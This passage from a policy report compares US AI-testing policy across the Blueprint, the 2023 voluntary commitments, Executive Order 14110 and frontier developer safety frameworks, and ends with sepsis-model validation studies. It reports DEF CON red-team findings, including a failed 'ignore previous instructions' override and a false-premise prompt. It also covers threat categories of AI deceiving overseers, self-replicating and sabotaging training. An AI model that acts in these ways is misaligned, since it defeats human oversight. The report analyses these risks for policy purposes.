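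Acceptance rates varied widely by challenge. Judges accepted 76 percent of the submissions for faulty math and 61 percent for invented geography, but only 24 percent for claims that one group of people is worth less than another and 20 percent for excusing human rights violations. These rates appear in a Washington Post article that ITPro Today republished as *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found*. Telling the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed all 580 times people tried it. Starting from a false premise worked much better. When asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected its economy, one chatbot accepted this and described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer.

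The organizers' 2024 report, summarized in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), concluded that people who give a chatbot their opinions and personal details may accidentally lead it to the answer they want to hear. The exercise in attacking chatbots therefore also found a problem of effectiveness, in the Blueprint's sense of whether a system works for the people who use it. The report called the event "an operationalization" of the Blueprint, and on this point the description is fair.

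The exercise fell short of the principle in other ways. The White House announced it as an assessment of "existing" systems, so it was not pre-deployment testing. Cattell told CyberScoop that the terms on which the companies agreed to take part were "more constraining than I'd like". CyberScoop expected that the final report would not allow comparisons between companies' models, whereas the Blueprint asks for public results on each system.

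### What the companies promised in July 2023

On July 21, 2023, before the DEF CON event, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. The first was to carry out "internal and external red-teaming" of their models, using independent experts and covering every major public release within the agreed scope. According to the accompanying fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), this testing would take place before release.

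The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the promises about particular models to generative models more powerful overall than any already on the market. This excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were both already public. For each significant new model within scope, the companies would publish a report on its limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, the safety evaluations they had run and the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose.

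The commitments and the first principle both cover testing before release, outside evaluators and public reports. But the companies did not promise to compare a model with existing human performance, consult the communities it might affect, or hold back a model that did badly. Those promises would have been better signs of the Blueprint's influence. The White House mentions NIST's framework in the commitments as an example of a shared standard but does not mention the Blueprint there. The Blueprint appears in the fact sheet only in a closing list of the administration's earlier work on AI.

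The companies also promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report unsafe behavior, or to add AI to their existing bug bounties. The mention of contests may come partly from the DEF CON event, which five of the seven companies had agreed to join by then or soon after, but it is at least as likely to come from the security industry.

More companies signed in September, and the White House changed the wording slightly for them. Under its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they had to give significant attention to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This made sense for companies whose products have a limited purpose, but it also let them decide which tests mattered.

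### Red-team reports under Executive Order 14110

In October 2023 President Biden turned part of this into a legal duty. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to do so. Until the department set its own criteria, the amount of computing power that a company used in training decided which models counted. Companies had to report continually on three matters:

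- their training activities, and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected these from theft
- the model's results in red-team tests, with any steps the company had taken in response

The tests were to follow guidance from NIST. Until NIST wrote it, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on subjects listed by the White House. That list closely follows the one in the July commitments.

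| Subject | July 2023 commitments | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Lower barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Lower barriers to biological weapons for non-state actors |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them |
| Tools | Interaction with other systems, including control of physical ones | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
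| Copying | Capacity to "self-replicate" | Possibility of "self-replication or propagation" |
| Society | Bias and discrimination | Not listed |

The immediate source of the reporting rule was therefore the companies' own promises. The White House left out only one subject, bias and discrimination, which is the one closest to the Blueprint. But the order's general definition of red-teaming includes searching for discriminatory outputs, so NIST could have added the subject later.

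The interim rule required a company to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had done none had nothing to report under that heading. Section 4.2 also did not prevent companies from releasing models with poor results. Press accounts sometimes made the reporting duty sound stronger than it was. The Washington Post article on DEF CON, for example, stated that companies had to perform red-team tests and report the results to the government before releasing a model.

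The legal basis explains some of these limits. The White House relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president ensure American industry can supply the national defense. Officials can use it to demand information for studies of an industry. It was a plausible basis for asking companies what their models could do, but it had little to do with the Blueprint's concern of protecting people such as patients and job applicants from faulty systems.

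The Blueprint appears in only two sections of the order: 2(d), on equity and civil rights, and 10.1, the instruction to OMB on agencies' own AI. Section 2(d) lists it among the steps the administration had already taken, alongside NIST's framework and an earlier order on racial equity. The Blueprint does not appear in section 2(a), the policy statement on safety, or in section 4.2.

The language on safety is nonetheless similar. In section 2(a) the White House called for ways to "test, understand, and mitigate risks" before systems are used, and for monitoring their performance afterwards, so that they "function as intended". Section 4.2 opens with the aim of ensuring the availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", which is close to the name of the Blueprint's first principle. But Executive Order 13960 had already used the same three words, and testing, mitigation and monitoring were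 ordinary practice.

The omission proves little in section 2(a), where the White House cited no earlier document at all. Section 4.1 is better evidence, because there the White House told NIST to build on the AI Risk Management Framework and a NIST framework for secure software. It could have added the Blueprint, as it did in section 10.1, but chose not to. The drafters seem to have regarded the Blueprint as a document about people's rights and the government's conduct, and the testing of powerful models as a matter for technical standards and national security.

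Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines that would help developers, especially those building dual-use models, carry out red-teaming. NIST also had to supplement its risk framework with guidance on generative AI and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with a focus on cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department had the same period to plan its own tools to evaluate whether a model could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or energy-security threats. The White House wanted these tools to work on models somewhat more capable than those of the day.

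### What happened before the revocation

The Commerce Department began by sending a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. It had received the first responses by September, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The Defense Production Act requires the department to keep this information confidential, so the public cannot tell how thorough the companies' red-teaming was.

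On September 9, 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning the survey into a permanent regulation. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) would require companies to notify the bureau each quarter of relevant work from that quarter and plans for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have to keep confirming this for seven quarters.

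The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the questions on red-teaming mainly on defense grounds. The government had to know whether the models were reliable enough to put into military equipment, where an error could cost lives, and whether an adversary could use them to develop weapons. The bureau's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), gave chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as examples, which went beyond the order's interim list. The bureau's goal of "safe and reliable" products resembles the Blueprint's, but the customer it had in mind was the military.

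The public had until October 11 to comment. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, when AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, collected a copy (AGORA, 2024), and the department never issued a final version. NIST published the supplement on generative AI in July 2024. But its guidelines on the misuse of dual-use models were still a draft in January 2025, so the four subjects on the order's interim list probably remained the working standard while the order lasted.

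President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Republicans had promised this in their 2024 platform, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. The White House said Biden's order had placed unnecessary burdens on companies and threatened the country's lead in AI. Trump also told officials to review everything the government had done under the old order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Neither the replacement order nor the White House's explanation included an assessment of the red-team reports. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within NIST in November 2023 to test models, survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

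### Whether red-teaming can stand in for the principle

*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler et al., 2023) argues that red-teaming is useful for finding particular flaws but cannot replace impact assessments, external audits and public participation. Friedler, who helped write the Blueprint, published it with colleagues in the same month that Biden signed the order.

OSTP's own examples support them. A red team looking for errors in the sepsis predictor would not learn whether nurses had started ignoring its alarms. Testers who attacked only the software of the delivery vans' cameras might have missed the effect on drivers' pay. An assessment that began by asking whom the system affects would probably have caught it.

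The term is also vague. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) compared published cases and found that they differed in their purpose, what the team tested, who did the testing, what resources they had, and what happened to the results. It warned that treating red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". A company can truthfully say it red-teamed a model whether a few employees spent a weekend on it or outside specialists spent months.

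At DEF CON, one participant got a chatbot to state that doctors have more value than people in other professions. The judges disagreed about whether this ranked some people above others or was an ordinary remark about a useful job. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, the head of safety at Cohere, told CyberScoop that red-teaming of language models was "super poorly defined". Researchers from Georgetown University's CSET returned to the convention a year later and found some progress but still had questions about how to do red-teaming, according to the center's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024).

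Friedler and colleagues had argued for using red-teaming alongside impact assessment and public consultation. In the 2023 order, the government instead assigned impact assessment and consultation to federal agencies and red-team reports to the developers of the most powerful models.

There is still a good case for red-teaming frontier models, because they differ from the systems OSTP had in mind. The makers of a sepsis predictor know its task and can collect realistic test cases, but the makers of a general-purpose chatbot cannot list everything people will ask it to do. By 2023, researchers had shown that a system built on GPT-4 could plan complex scientific experiments, some of which involved making chemical weapons. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed out in CNAS (2023) that there was no straightforward way to identify all such abilities, and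 he welcomed the companies' promise of outside testing for that reason. A person who thinks like an attacker is well suited to looking for them, particularly when the risk is deliberate misuse. The Blueprint also asked developers to consider misuse, but OSTP gave them little advice on how to test for it.

Microsoft's experience supports a limited version of this case. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel et al. (2024) conclude that people are crucial to red-teaming, although automation can help them cover more risks. They also distinguish red-teaming from safety benchmarking, which scores models on a fixed set of questions, and note that harms such as bias are common but difficult to measure. A red team can discover a problem that no one had thought to include in a benchmark, but testers then need another method to find out how common it is.

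Public exercises may have a separate value. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and a partner group, recommends them as a way to teach people how generative AI can fail and to put communities' concerns at the center. Such exercises are the closest that later red-teaming has come to the Blueprint's idea of consultation, and they have spread abroad. In November 2024, Singapore's government held a challenge with Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that Chowdhury leads, partly because most red-teaming had focused on Western cultures, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). A second round followed in 2026, according to the Singapore agency IMDA (2026).

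The AI Village has meanwhile moved closer to formal testing. Its organizers admit in *Generative Red Team 3* that companies had difficulty using the findings from the first two DEF CON events at scale. In the third, participants instead attack the evaluations that developers use to support their claims about a model, and try to show that a model can pass them without behaving as described.

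## Which systems are tested, and for which harms

In the Blueprint, OSTP decided which systems need testing, and for which harms, based on how a system affects people. A year later, in Executive Order 14110, the White House based that decision on what a model might be able to do and, as a stopgap, on the computing power used to train it. The companies that build frontier models base it on short lists of possible catastrophes that they write themselves.

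### The Blueprint's two-part test

The Blueprint covers automated systems that have "the potential to meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. OSTP did not limit it to AI because technical definitions change as fast as the technology does, and because less sophisticated tools can also do harm.

Almost any program that deals with people or decisions meets the first condition, so the second does most of the sorting. OSTP spelled out what it covers:

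- Rights: free speech, voting, privacy, and protection from discrimination, excessive punishment and unlawful surveillance, whether a government or a company runs the system.
- Opportunities: fair access to education, housing, credit, jobs and other programs.
- Access: health care, financial services, safety, social services, government benefits, and "non-deceptive information about goods and services".

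Information about goods and services is a wide entry that could cover a shop's online assistant. The word "potential" widens the test further, because a system can be in scope before it has harmed anyone.

The Blueprint's test for which systems it covers sets no minimum size of harm. OSTP wanted protective measures to be proportionate to the harm or the risk of it but gave no levels or cutoffs, so the maker of a low-stakes tool has to judge how much testing is enough. This is tolerable in a nonbinding white paper. OMB's binding rules for agencies cover a narrower set of systems, which it now calls "high-impact" AI.

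OSTP left national security and defense to their own safeguards and expected that some other settings, such as school building security and automated medical diagnosis, would need their own guidance.

A 2019 Idaho law, which OSTP cited as an example, covers tools based on what they are used for. Courts use pretrial risk assessments to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Idaho bars any such tool until someone has shown that it is free of bias against legally protected groups. The rule applies whether the tool adds up points or runs a neural network.

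### Dangerous ability and computing power

Executive Order 14110 applied to dual-use foundation models, which the White House defined partly by size (at least tens of billions of parameters) and partly by dangerous ability. The order gives three examples of such ability:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
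- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception

A model qualifies as a dual-use foundation model by performing dangerous tasks well. The definition does not include effectiveness in the Blueprint's sense, so the poor performance of the Blueprint's sepsis predictor could not have made it qualify.

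The definition was also hard to apply to planned models, because a company cannot be sure what a model can do until it has trained and tested it. The White House wanted reports on those models too, so it used computing power as a provisional test. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough connections between their machines.

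A cluster exactly at that limit of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations. In practice it would take longer, since no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for days. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the same cluster would pass it in about 17 minutes at full speed. The White House did not explain in the order why the thresholds differ. Presumably it regarded a modest model that specializes in genetic material as more dangerous than a general model of the same size.

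Computing power is easy to check, because a company knows the figure before training starts and officials need not run tests, but it is a poor guide to ability. Companies had to report very large models even if they had no dangerous skills, but did not have to report smaller models that had them. The risk of missing dangerous smaller models has grown since 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) noted that advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training" as earlier methods needed. Even so, the provisional figures probably applied for as long as the order lasted.

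### How developers choose harms

Developer safety frameworks also cover dangerous capabilities, but each company decides which ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared 12 companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most set capability thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

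Three frameworks show the range of systems and harms tested. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework because its model Astra had come close to the highest cybersecurity threshold. The OpenAI thresholds below are from the 2025 text.

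Each company sets a minimum level of harm. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic gives no number and refers to "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Google DeepMind covers severe harm and, since April 2026, "significant" harm from weapons and from models that escape human control.

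OpenAI then applies five criteria, and an ability becomes a Tracked Category, which the company measures for each major release, only if the risk meets all five:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the model to the harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches the minimum level.
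- Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

In 2025 these criteria left OpenAI with three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion, saying that it did not meet the criteria and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company now deals with persuasion by restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating influence operations. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has a threshold for harmful manipulation, although it calls the threshold exploratory.

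| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons | Two thresholds, High and Critical | One critical level and a lower one |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under research | Same levels as chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Two thresholds | One critical level |
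| AI that speeds up AI research | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two critical levels |
| AI that acts against its overseers | One threshold | Related abilities under research | One lower level |
| Manipulation of people's beliefs | No threshold | Left to other policies | One exploratory critical level |

The list of harms depends heavily on which risks can be measured. OpenAI, for example, expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones, but it cannot fully study nuclear risks outside a classified setting, so they remain a subject of research.

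### What a capability threshold says

A typical threshold specifies whom a model might help, what it would help them do, and what they could do without it. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

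Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons instead assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace that specialist from the weapon's design to its release.

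Thresholds for AI research concern the speed of progress. Anthropic's is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. The baseline for the doubling is the fastest rate that people achieved over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. The company includes this threshold because rapid research could bring all the other dangers sooner.

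One of Anthropic's four thresholds depends partly on how people use a model, as the Blueprint's test does. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough that they could plausibly commit sabotage with irreversible consequences. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

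### Who decides

OSTP left it to each developer to decide whether a system could meaningfully affect people. The frontier companies have formal procedures, but most of the decisions stay inside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of the directors. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders approves the threat models behind the thresholds and recommends what to do about each model. Senior management then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind refers to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. The Substack commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's governance section "thin" and notes that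 the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

The companies also revise their thresholds often. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions since May 2024. Anthropic has a longer record, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes were clarifications. In April, for example, Anthropic explained that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity. But the May version changed the threshold for novel weapons itself, to better match the danger the company had in mind.

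A company that writes the threshold, tests the model and can change the wording has a lot of room to conclude that the model has not crossed it. There are still good reasons to revise a threshold for models that do not exist yet, and Anthropic admits it cannot say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one.

Whether a model has reached Anthropic's threshold for AI research is hard to judge. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed more subjective assessment than it would like. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had as of July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early warning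 threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what current models had done.

OpenAI reached a similar point in cybersecurity, announcing in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation requires stronger safeguards, even during development.

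### Asking people or imagining attacks

The companies and OSTP also differ in how they find risks. OSTP began with consultation because it thought the overall effect of a system may be easiest to see in a community. It defined communities broadly to include neighborhoods, families, online connections, Tribes and formal organizations. OSTP wrote that US law has long protected individuals but has sometimes struggled with harm that shows most clearly in a group. For example, residents will notice if an algorithm sends a police patrol to their street every night, even though each patrol looks ordinary by itself.

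In another of OSTP's cases, a social media platform's moderation system silenced Black people who had quoted racist messages to criticize them. Testers who tried the system on separate sets of racist and harmless posts could have missed this, but people who regularly respond to abuse online could have warned the company if it had consulted them.

OSTP also wanted developers to consider people who never use a system. Some apps turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, and most of the victims are women. A developer that surveys only the apps' satisfied users will hear no complaints. OSTP pointed to existing ways to involve the public, such as the National Institutes of Health's research program with communities and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's public technology assessments.

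Consulting affected communities works less well for dangers that nobody has experienced. Residents at a public meeting cannot be expected to know which laboratory step keeps amateurs from making a pathogen, and discussing it there would be unwise. Developers would have to get that knowledge from specialists, whom OSTP also wanted them to consult. Consultation is also difficult for a general-purpose chatbot because it affects nearly everyone.

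Frontier developers instead start with a threat scenario. Specialists describe a path to severe harm, such as a small group releasing a known pathogen, and divide it into stages. OpenAI uses five for biological weapons: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The specialists next work out where people now fail and what help from a model would let them succeed. Google DeepMind then sets its thresholds at the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause the harm. The specialists write tests only after these steps.

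OpenAI draws on its own research and, where it sees fit, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government, but it does not list the public. The main argument for this approach is that some harms have to be prevented before they happen even once. OpenAI notes that experience from past releases helps with known risks, but that a new kind of risk may call for safeguards against harms that have never happened.

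Testing organized around specific threats can miss a harm that nobody thought of. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) organizes its analysis by threat, and one of the claims it has to defend is that its threat modeling is sufficient. Google DeepMind says it keeps looking for further areas of severe risk.

The companies deliberately exclude other harms. The sepsis predictor would fail OpenAI's "net new" criterion because hospitals were using it before frontier AI could have made a difference. The moderation system falls far below the severity minimum. Persuasion usually works slowly and alongside many other influences, so it probably fails the last criterion, though OpenAI has not said which criterion ruled it out.

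The companies also work on smaller harms. OpenAI studies bias and emotional well-being, Anthropic has a usage policy and a team researching effects on society, and Google has its AI Principles. But the frameworks do not set thresholds for these harms, so even a very poor score on a bias test, for example, would not require stronger protections under them.

The Blueprint and developer safety frameworks both aim to protect people who never use the system, such as most victims of a pandemic that a chatbot helped cause. Under the Blueprint, those people help identify the risks, while under developer frameworks experts do. Relying on experts makes sense for pathogens but is harder to defend for manipulation, because the people whose beliefs are at stake have relevant knowledge.

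### Four systems put through the tests

Four examples show where the approaches overlap. The first is a hospital risk score that adds points for age, blood pressure and test results, which nurses use to decide which patients to check. The second is a program that a state agency uses to compare applicants' income with the rules for food assistance and recommend refusals. The third is an airline's customer-service chatbot built on a large company's model. The fourth is a new frontier model that its developer has trained but not released. A system counts as "covered" by the executive order if a company had to report to the government about it.

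| System | Blueprint (2022) | Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | Developer safety frameworks (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk score | Covered: health care | Not covered | Not covered |
| Benefits-eligibility tool | Covered: government benefits | Not covered | Not covered |
| Customer-service chatbot | Covered if it can mislead customers about services | Only the model underneath, if large enough | Only the model underneath, if it is a frontier model |
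| Unreleased frontier model | Probably covered, if the developer plans to release it | Covered above 10^26 operations, even at the planning stage | Covered, with limits for models in internal use only |

The hospital score and the benefits tool meet only the Blueprint's test. They qualify even though a nurse or caseworker has the final word, because OSTP included systems that "aid decisions". Neither has close to tens of billions of parameters or could help anyone build a weapon. If a federal hospital used a version of the score learned from patient data, OMB's rules on high-impact AI would probably apply too.

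An airline's chatbot and the model inside it undergo different tests. The model's developer will have checked whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, but not whether it tells passengers the right refund policy. The Blueprint covers harms like wrong refund information, and the airline would be responsible for checking for them.

Only the frontier model can meet all three tests, and the companies have different rules for assessing one that stays unreleased. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any internal-only agents that substantially advance the frontier. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release, though it may skip this for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. It also reviews high-risk internal uses for dangers from AI research and loss of control. Anthropic's regular risk reports cover an internal model if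 its risks from sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those of models already covered. They must at least cover any model the company is using for large-scale research without human direction.

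## How a system is tested before release

Under the Blueprint, the developer of a covered system should show that it works before people rely on it. Testing should take place under realistic conditions and compare the system with human performance. These requirements are easiest to judge on a real case. The sepsis predictor, one of OSTP's examples, is a good one because researchers have studied two versions of it at several hospitals. Frontier developers test mostly for dangerous abilities, so a high score on their tests can mean that a system is more dangerous.

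### The sepsis predictor against hospital records

Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, built the sepsis predictor into its patient records. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and a score above a threshold set by the hospital triggers an alert. Epic developed and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

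Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the claim on records from their own hospitals, covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and got 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, about 7 percent. With the threshold at 6, which is within the range Epic recommended, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or two-thirds. Only 12 percent of the stays it flagged involved sepsis, so staff who checked each patient only at the first alert would have examined eight people to find one case.

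Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, explained the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified past sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way can score well by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, since the two groups had defined the onset of sepsis differently. But only the Michigan definition fits the Blueprint's call for realistic conditions, because a warning is useful only if it arrives before the doctor has acted.

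The Michigan researchers also compared the model with ordinary care. Of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would have had to review about 38 flagged stays to find each of these patients.

Epic used the same number in its defense, saying that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic also said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. That is a fair point about false alarms, which every hospital has to trade against missed cases, but it does not explain the area under the curve of 0.63, which takes every possible threshold into account.

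OSTP's human baseline is clear enough when an algorithm replaces a person, but it is awkward to apply to a sepsis alert, which supplements the work of doctors and nurses. A model that misses two-thirds of cases could still help if it caught the ones staff miss, and a more accurate model could do harm by distracting them. It is therefore more useful to compare how staff perform with and without the alerts.

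### What changed with the second version

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train further on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2021 study, tested it at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Two further studies followed within months. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

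| Study | What the researchers tested | Area under the curve | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan (2021) | Version 1, 38,455 stays | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | Version 2, tuned to each site, 227,091 encounters | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Version 2, trained locally, 198,494 encounters | 0.85 to 0.94 | 11% (research definition of sepsis) |
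| Tuttle and colleagues | Version 2, not tuned, 31,951 stays | 0.86 per stay, 0.62 per prediction | 14.5% per stay, 4% per prediction |

The second version is clearly better. The first version scored only 0.65 to 0.84 at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Most alerts are still false, largely because sepsis is uncommon. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the 2026 study had sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of them, or about 25 people, the model also raised alerts for 17 percent of the other 959, or about 163. Only 25 of the 188 alerts, or 13 percent, were right.

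The differences between hospitals support OSTP's request for new tests in new settings. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, but Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold, and Michigan would have missed more patients with Emory's. The model was least accurate at the two purely academic referral centers, where patients tend to be more complex and more of them develop sepsis after admission. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a stay if the patient has no blood count yet, and 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases began in that period.

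Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Because the doctors could see the model's alerts, an alert could prompt the orders that later counted as proof it was right. The researchers thought this effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and staff had already been receiving alerts from the first version. They would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

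Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, came closer to the Blueprint's idea of a test before deployment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes running the second version there from March to August 2024, before the hospitals considered using it. The software stored its scores without showing them to clinicians. The researchers also read 35 randomly chosen patient records to check that their automated method identified sepsis correctly, a small example of the manual testing that OSTP wanted alongside automated tests.

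The researchers found that accuracy depended on the definition of sepsis. The model scored 0.94 under the definition that underlies hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the research definition that Epic used to train it, and 0.85 under the definition for public health surveillance. Accuracy also depended on where the patient was. In predicting sepsis within eight hours, the model scored 0.90 in the emergency department but only 0.76 in intensive care. A silent test measures accuracy without the alerts influencing care, but it cannot show how nurses will respond to them. To satisfy the Blueprint, a hospital would also need a trial with staff.

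A model's score also depends on how its predictions are counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at three Boston-area hospitals. The model scored 0.86 when they counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when they judged its predictions hour by hour, which is closer to how staff encounter them. The hourly predictions produced about 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting by stay makes the model look better because patients without sepsis often go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm.

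Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting, a common remedy in which the software sends no new alerts for some hours after each one. Wong and colleagues recommend it to spare staff repeated alerts. In the simulation, however, an eight-hour mute reduced the score to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct alerts. Tuning the model to the three hospitals would probably have improved these results.

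None of the three 2026 studies measured whether patients did better with the alerts than without them. Wong and colleagues came closest to comparing the model with doctors by counting only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. The model still scored 0.80 to 0.90, and its correct predictions were typically one to seven hours ahead. This is good evidence that the second version can give doctors information they do not yet have. The first version, as tested at Michigan in 2021, would have had trouble meeting the Blueprint's standard. The second might meet it at one hospital but not another.

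### How governments tested two models in 2024

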